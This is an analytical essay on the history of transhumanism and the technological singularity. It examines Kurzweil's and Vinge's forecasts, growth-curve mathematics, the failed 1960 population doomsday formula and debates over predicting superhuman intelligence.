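# Transhumanism, the Singularity and the Measurement of Machine Intelligence

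## What the two ideas are and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change, usually through machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for earlier expectations to hold. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Both ideas took their modern form in the second half of the twentieth century, and people often conflate them in public discussion because many of the same people have promoted both. However, the singularity is a forecast that events can prove right or wrong, while transhumanism is a judgement about what is good, so the failure of the forecast would not refute it.

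A person can therefore hold either idea without the other. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity. Some think it likely, while others think that AI will probably never bring any very sudden change. The transhumanist programme also does not need superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom thinks that genetic engineering, memory drugs, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine could together transform human life without it. He helped found the movement's main association, so he is well placed to know what its members believe, but he is not a detached observer.

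Other people take forecasts of radical change seriously but draw the opposite conclusion from transhumanists. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that AI, nanotechnology and genetics would eventually create such dangers that people should give up developing them. Bioconservatives, Bostrom's name for those who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, hold a similar view. They agree with transhumanists that technology could substantially change the human condition in this century, but their main worry is that it will succeed.

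### Transhumanism, from Huxley to the Declaration

Historians disagree about where transhumanism began. Bostrom starts with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who searched for a herb of immortality, and continues through Renaissance humanism to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian Ingrid Dunér (2025) objects that a definition this broad includes almost anything. She ties transhumanism to evolutionary thought after Darwin, and to Julian Huxley in particular.

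Bostrom credits Julian Huxley (1887–1975), a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, with what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism", in a 1957 book. Dunér, who worked through Huxley's papers, dates Huxley's first use to 1951. On 11 February that year Huxley wrote a private note proposing the word as a name for "the religion of the future", and in April he used it in a public lecture in Washington. The 1957 book made the word known. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, but he meant the coming together of different groups under one ideology, not a change in human nature.

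Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* argues that humans now determine the direction of evolution on Earth whether they want to or not, as if someone had made them managing director of the business without asking. He thought their job was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and that most people live far below their capacity. The means he proposed were the scientific study of human nature, better education, techniques of spiritual development, more beautiful towns and a population policy that put the quality of people before their number. Huxley was also a committed eugenicist, and Dunér records that he became president of the Eugenics Society two years after the essay. Thinking machines do not appear in *Transhumanism*. Huxley defined the idea modestly, as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but he wrote that once enough people believed in it, the species would stand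 at the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

How much the present movement owes to Huxley is disputed. The philosopher Max More, who gave transhumanism its modern definition, holds that Huxley never developed his evolutionary outlook into a philosophical position. Natasha Vita-More, another leading figure, has called the supposed link a misconception. Dunér disagrees with both. She argues that Huxley helped to shape a picture of the future in which humanity uses science to direct its own evolution, and that the later movement inherited this picture whether or not its members had read him. Her case for a shared idea is persuasive, but direct influence is harder to show because the later transhumanists preferred to present themselves as new and seldom discussed their sources.

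Several people promoted related ideas in the meantime. Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of later revival, with a book in the early 1960s. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught courses in New York and in 1989 published *Are You a Transhuman?*. The book listed supposed signs that a person was becoming posthuman, including prostheses, heavy use of telecommunications and frequent world travel. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why flying should bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

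An organised movement began with the Extropians. In 1988 More and a collaborator who went by the name Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy*, a title they meant as the opposite of entropy. More's essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" followed in 1990, and the two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order gave the group a libertarian leaning, and More later replaced it with "open society". The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list was more important, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

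Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association early in 1998. They wanted to bring together transhumanists of every political persuasion and make the movement more academically respectable. By 2005 the association, now called Humanity+, had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. One of its two founding documents was the Transhumanist Declaration, which its supporters have since revised. The March 2009 version has eight points. It expresses hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings and involuntary suffering, and supports wide personal choice over enhancement. It also warns of scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and calls for heavy funding to reduce such risks. It mentions future "artificial intellects" once, among the beings whose well-being should count, but doesn't mention the singularity or predict any dates.

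### The singularity, from von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, his 1958 tribute to his late colleague. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long, and it doesn't explain what would cause the singularity or mention machine intelligence.

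The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the Singularity without using the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also wrote, in a sentence collected at organism.earth, that human survival depends on building one early.

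Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It gives his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as the earliest printed use in this sense. In that piece, Vinge compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write.

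Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might come about: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an intimate link between person and computer, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first is AI in the usual sense, and the last two are things a transhumanist might want for their own sake. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gave dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

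By 1993 the word "singularity" already had two meanings. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress that had become very fast. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. He used long-run trends in computing to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The subtitle of the 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, links his forecast to transhumanism.

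By then the two ideas had been mixing for some time. According to Dunér, More printed a list of futuristic words in an early issue of *Extropy* that included "singularity", "posthuman" and "immortalism". In 1991 another Extropian, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word soon came to mean someone who acts to bring one about. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote a set of Singularitarian Principles and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to hasten the event, but within months he began to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the question of how to make it so. He still expected superintelligence but changed his view of whether its early arrival would be good.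 Describing that change requires separating the forecast from the judgment of its value.

### Three schools that share a word

The growing number of meanings of "singularity" annoyed Yudkowsky, so in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) he sorted them into three schools. He gave each school a fairly cautious core claim and a bolder strong claim.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that the future will bring more change than the past did, contrary to what people expect, because each advance in technology helps produce the next one faster. Its strong claim is that technological change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive.

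The **event horizon** thesis comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything gadgets alone could bring. Its strong claim is that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind, so the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did.

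The idea of an **intelligence explosion** goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which whoever is made smarter can use the gain to find the next improvement. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before meeting any physical limit.

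Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, and smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. An adherent of the strong event horizon thesis must reject the forecast for the years after that arrival, because it would require outguessing a superior mind. An adherent of the strong intelligence explosion must also reject it, because Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improve chips, and faster minds would exceed that pace. Yudkowsky spelled out only these two contradictions, but a third follows from his definitions. Predicting a rapid ascent that ends in superintelligence contradicts the strong event horizon thesis, which holds that the period after smarter-than-human AI arrives is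 unpredictable.

All of these conflicts concern what happens after the machine arrives. The schools can share arguments about the period before that, and their founders did. Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is an accelerating-change argument, and he quoted Good's explosion with approval. He was consistent because he used the curve only to date the event. Kurzweil is more open to objection because he places human-level AI in 2029 and then extends the curves another sixteen years to 2045, through a period when the other two schools say they are no longer a guide.

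Yudkowsky also rejected two uses of the word "singularity". One was the rumour that some huge, unspecified technological event is coming. The other came from an old Extropian FAQ, which defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objected that this is only a definition, with no premises behind it and no conclusion that follows from it.

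### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The strong claims also differ in whether they assume exponential or hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the quantity would become infinite within a finite time.

Suppose that some measure of technology takes 8 years to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time in years is then 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …. This infinite series sums to 16, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 16 years.

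| Year | Exponential (every doubling takes 8 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 15½ | 3.8 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | no finite value |

The right-hand column follows the formula 16/(16 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. At *t* = 16 it divides by zero, which makes year 16 a mathematical singularity. Each doubling in the column takes half as long as the last. If each took nine tenths as long instead, there would still be a singularity, but after 80 years rather than 16. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, whereas an exponential quantity grows by the same percentage each year.

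An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and no point on it is special. Reading a date for the singularity off such a curve requires choosing a threshold first, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the date depends on that choice. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a specific date, but no physical quantity becomes infinite, so that date cannot be a literal prediction. The process must stop following the formula by then, either because it hits a limit or because something new takes over.

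In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, if each improvement leads on average to 0.9 of another, a single initial improvement yields ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth generation of improvements is more than a hundred times the size of the first. If every generation takes the same time, this growth is exponential in calendar time. Vinge suggested that generations would get shorter when he wrote of new entities on "a still-shorter time scale". If each generation is quicker than the last by a fixed fraction, infinitely many would fit before a particular date.

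### The machines now in question

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky argued about machines that did not exist. The present argument is mostly about large language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. A large language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With suitable software around it, the same process can write code, operate other programs and carry out long tasks.

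The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions, called weights. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them. The model predicts the next fragment of an existing text, and the procedure compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, developers train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

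Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or faulty programs to repair, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers can then compare a model's score with another model's or a person's. The score measures performance on the tasks in the set and doesn't establish how well the model would do other work.

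Good had assumed that building an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Training allowed engineers to build capable systems without that understanding, and without much understanding of the systems themselves. They can read every weight in a model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, a condition known as opacity. Interpretability research tries to reduce opacity by working out which patterns of activity inside a trained model correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning, then altering those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected.

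## The case from long-run acceleration

Kurzweil drew his argument for a singularity from the history of technology as a whole, long before large language models, and it does not depend on how any particular machine works. He calls it the law of accelerating returns and set it out in an essay of that name (Kurzweil, 2001).

Kurzweil argues that people use the methods of one stage of technology to create the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the last. He told the website Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, whereas today's designers choose some high-level parameters and software works out a dozen levels of detail. He sees the same feedback in biology and treats technology as a continuation of evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds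 of thousands. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Progress has no agreed unit, so a sum like that is hard to check. Computing power is easier to measure. Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

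Moore's law explains only the last part of that graph. Kurzweil counts five methods of computing, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved quickly until it approached its limits, and then another took over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and be followed by three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

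Kurzweil also offers a mathematical model in which computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to computing power. *W* therefore grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

Kurzweil considers it conservative to assume that computing power is only proportional to knowledge, because inventions often multiply each other's effects. But his model also assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know, and there is evidence against that. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.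 Increasing research effort can make up for this decline, and in computing it did for decades. Continued exponential growth then depends on how long people can keep increasing the effort, which is a matter of economics rather than a law of evolution.

### Kurzweil's dates and what changed in 2024

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, meaning a machine with every ability that people have. He expects the singularity in 2045, when he thinks people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

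To get from the graph to a date, he needs an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years. This is true of moderate errors. If the amount of computing that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months, a tenfold error moves the dates by about four and a half years, but a thousandfold error moves them by thirteen.

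Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as Losey (2024) notes in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*. He describes the 2045 merger in more specific terms there. According to Publishers Weekly, he predicts that brain–computer interfaces will add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the human neocortex. The 2029 date for a machine to pass the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation, goes back to his 1999 book. He deserves credit for keeping to it while most experts thought it far too early.

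The curve behind the dates has changed, though. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data curved upwards on a logarithmic graph, where ordinary exponential growth is a straight line. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that the same measure was "an absolutely straight line". The doubling time has also lengthened, from a year in the essay to about sixteen months in the new book, according to a summary by the Live Forever Club.

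Kurzweil's 2001 formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y* is 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11). For 2023 this comes to about 10 million billion. On Science Friday he gave the latest figure as 135 billion for one dollar, or 135,000 billion for $1,000, which is about eighty times less. The two figures may not count exactly the same kind of calculation, but an eightyfold shortfall equals more than eight years of growth at the current doubling time. Steady exponential growth over some 85 years is still remarkable. But Kurzweil kept the same dates even though growth fell well short of the 2001 curve, so the dates probably depend less on the curve than he suggests.

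### How his forecasts have done

Kurzweil offers his record as a reason to trust his method. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made detailed forecasts for 2009, and Kurzweil (2010) scored them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 forecasts, he marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% he still quoted to Fortune (2017).

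He called a forecast "essentially correct" if it was only a few years early, because the book gave decades rather than years. He also read his wording generously. He had forecast that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves.

Other people graded Kurzweil's forecasts much lower than he did. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Among nine volunteers Armstrong recruited himself, 42% of grades were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, which a colleague recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded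 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at judging his own accuracy.

The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them on the same scale, and about half of the grades were an outright "false". One forecast was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and every volunteer who graded it rejected it.

It is hard to know how good a score of 42% is. Armstrong points out that these were not yes-or-no questions, so even 30% is well above chance, but nobody has worked out what an informed guesser would have scored in 1999. Many of the forecasts also depend on the same trend, so they succeed or fail together. I would not call the record bad, since several of the failed forecasts, such as translating phones and self-driving cars, came true later. But Kurzweil's method is meant to predict dates as well as direction,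 and his dates were often too early.

### A date that has already passed

The date of another forecast has now passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the population was still finite, and it remains so.

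The reasoning behind the curve resembles Kurzweil's. In most species, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population would master its environment better and grow faster per head. Their fitted formula was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the world population and *t* is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. At the start of 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raised to the power 0.99 that is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. At the start of 2025 only 1.87 years were left, and the same steps give 96 billion.

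| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population, UN estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula, if anything, underestimated world population. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population ahead of the formula as late as 1994, although on current estimates the two were about level by then. After that, population quickly fell behind the formula's predictions.

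The formula failed because births did not keep up with the growth it implied. It gives a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 53% in 2025. To grow by 53% in a year, the world would need more than one birth for every woman and girl alive. Growth has instead slowed since the 1960s, mainly because birth rates fell, as the Albanian fact-checking group Faktoje (2024) explains. People kept inventing things but stopped using the gains to raise larger families. The 1960 paper discussed cutting births to just over two children per family, but only as a policy that would be extraordinarily difficult to carry out, and its formula could not represent such a change.

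The data never fixed the date as firmly as the named Friday suggests. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, shows that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, and extrapolated to a singularity in 2030.

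This extrapolation was better tested than most. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates seemed to be converging on the true date. The formula also had a plausible mechanism, and it then matched new data for more than thirty years. It still failed once the mechanism changed. A forecaster tracking the number of children per woman would have seen the change well before it showed in the total population, which is a reason to study what drives a curve as well as its shape.

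### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data on the growth of complexity Kurzweil used in his 2005 book, thinks Kurzweil has chosen the wrong curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in the real world is the early part of an S-curve, or logistic curve, which climbs steeply, slows as it nears a ceiling and then flattens. A population of bacteria in a dish follows this curve as its food runs out.

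Modis also estimates how much growth is left. Kurzweil often writes of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis calculates that this point comes on an S-curve when the quantity has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that only about a tenfold increase remains after the knee, which is far too little for a singularity.

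However, this calculation depends on where the knee is, and an exponential has none. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If computing had reached its knee when Kurzweil published his 2005 book, it would have had about a tenfold gain left. Instead, according to David Honigmann's figures in *The Spectator*, the number of computations per second that a dollar buys rose from 12 million in 2005 to about 48 billion in 2024, a 4,000-fold gain. Modis has misjudged a ceiling himself. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. He presented the figure as a rough illustration, but it shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling even for a percentage, which cannot go above 100.

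Early data cannot show whether growth has a ceiling, or where it is. Suppose a quantity starts at about 1 and doubles at regular intervals. The table compares unlimited exponential growth with two S-curves, whose ceilings are 1,000 and a million.

| Intervals | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
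| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five intervals the three columns differ by about 3%, less than the error in most historical data. The difference is small early on because an S-curve that has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling is lower than the matching exponential by that same fraction. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 50% at half the ceiling. The 1960 population estimates scattered around their fitted curve by about 7%, and errors of that size would hide a ceiling until growth had reached roughly a fifteenth of it. In practice the ceiling stays hidden for longer, because a forecaster who doesn't know the true growth rate will fit a slightly slower exponential, which removes part of the gap.

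Steady exponential growth is also hard to distinguish from growth that is speeding up. Li and colleagues calculate how many separate improvements an observer would need to see to tell them apart. With their illustrative values and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 30 improvements of 10% each, which would make the technology roughly sixteen times better. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement as it arrives, but real observers do neither.

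Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he replies that a new curve begins as the old one flattens. When vacuum tubes could shrink no further, for example, the pressure to find something better produced the transistor. He says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Computing has gone through four such transitions in a century, which supports him. But this record shows only that a successor has usually arrived, and his law of accelerating returns does not explain why the next one must arrive in time. The law also did not help him identify the successor. He expected nanotubes, but much of the fall in the cost of computing after 2019 came from silicon graphics processors.

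Fisher and Severini think that neither side can win this argument with curves, because each has assumed the pattern it claims to find. They suggest comparing how fast new ideas and new bottlenecks arrive. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, grows steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if ideas grow faster. This makes the disagreement clearer but does not settle it. They go too far when they conclude that such questions may never have answers, since the question raised by the 1960 forecast was answered.

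### From computing power to intelligence

Even a perfectly reliable computing trend would only predict computing power, and Kurzweil says that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In 2001 he expected the rest to come from copying the design of the brain. He wrote that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting biological data with understanding it, and that understanding grows much more slowly.

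Developers built large language models in a different way, by training them on text, which required enormous amounts of computing but no map of the brain. This partly vindicates Kurzweil, because training on that scale would have been unaffordable on the machines of 2001. A trend in the price of computing can show roughly when someone will be able to afford a calculation of a given size, and so when a method that needs it becomes worth trying, but it can't show which method will work.

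The graph of 49 machines also cannot show how much ability the extra computing will produce. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that the singularity is a claim about the growth of machine intelligence, which the graph does not measure. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing added ten points to a model's score on some test. If computing doubled every sixteen months, the score would rise by ten points every four and a half years, a straight line even though computing grew exponentially. A billionfold increase in computing would add ninety points. If doubling the computing doubled the ability instead, the two would grow at the same rate. Kurzweil's billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045 assumes a relation like this second one. Only tests of the systems themselves can show which relation is closer to the truth, and the answer may vary from one task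 to another.

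## The case that the future after superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

Unlike Kurzweil, Vinge thought that human forecasts would fail soon after superhuman intelligence arrived. His 1993 essay is the main source for the event horizon thesis, although it also contains many predictions.

### Vinge's argument

According to Vinge, animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. They would also take over invention, including the invention of still more intelligent machines.

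Vinge's conclusion about forecasting also needs a premise that he leaves implicit, which is that forecasts of politics, markets and technology rest on models of what human minds can do and will want. Once greater minds drive events, those models describe the wrong actors. Vinge therefore called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the problem first, when their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

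The strength of the argument depends on how the greater minds differ from ours. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. In his example, captors who think a million times more slowly than you do lock you in a house. You could plan your escape for ten years while about five minutes passed for them. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind. A dog's mind could run at very high speed for a thousand years without reaching any human insight, and Vinge thought that merely speeding up a human mind would fall short in a similar way.

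Weak superhumanity would upset predictions about timing, since four centuries of thinking would fit into an afternoon. But the thinking would still be human in kind, and models of human motives would still apply. The thesis therefore depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Ordinary models of behaviour assume separate people with lasting identities, so they would not apply to such minds. Vinge admits that this is speculation. The difference between dogs and humans shows that minds can differ in kind, but it doesn't show that there is another such step above us.

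### The routes through people

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing humans, either by linking them closely with computers or by improving the brain biologically. Vinge called progress through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier than AI, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems. His suggestions ranged from entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments to connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures.

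The route to superhuman intelligence affects how much people could foresee. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk, describes the hope that people who were themselves becoming smarter might find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. Vinge thought this more plausible if the change was gradual. He did not think making people smarter was clearly safer than building AI, because humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

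AI has advanced the furthest so far. The internet mattered as much as Vinge expected, partly because it supplied much of the text on which developers train language models, a reason he did not give. Brain implants have let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they have not made anyone superhuman. Nobody has used biology to raise human intelligence beyond its natural range.

### The dates and the signs

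Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence to be created within that time. By March 2023, when the thirty years ended, no one had created it, though one could argue about whether the means existed.

He also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast has held so far, with four years left. He repeated the range in notes from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), and again in 2010. By then he defined the event as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Today's systems surpass most people at many tasks, but not all, so they do not meet that definition.

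Vinge also listed signs that should appear beforehand:

- Automation would replace people in higher and higher-level jobs, and true technological unemployment would eventually follow. Language models now do a good deal of professional work, including programming, but lasting mass unemployment has not appeared.
- Radical ideas would spread faster. Vinge thought the delay had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might simply be ageing. Nobody has a good measure of this.
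- Other creative workers would meet the science-fiction writers' difficulty. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once technology could make anything visible commonplace. Image and video generators have made that worry much more widespread.

In 1998 Vinge proposed the most useful sign of whether a singularity was coming, which was how engineers built large systems. He would bet against a singularity if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought one likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. In that case, within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Large language models fit the second case fairly well, because developers train them instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and the same question can produce different answers.

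The alternative was what Vinge half-jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which held that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponentially better hardware would then bring only steady gains. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he listed some symptoms, including failed software projects and demand for hardware that lagged behind Moore's law. Demand for computing has since soared, but that does not refute the Counterpoint, since developers might be buying so much hardware because each further gain needs so much more of it.

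### What Hanson's critics thought they could predict

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. He published their comments, with Vinge's replies, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians' email list. Most of these critics accepted that machines could match humans, which Vinge was used to hearing people doubt. Their most common complaint was about his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

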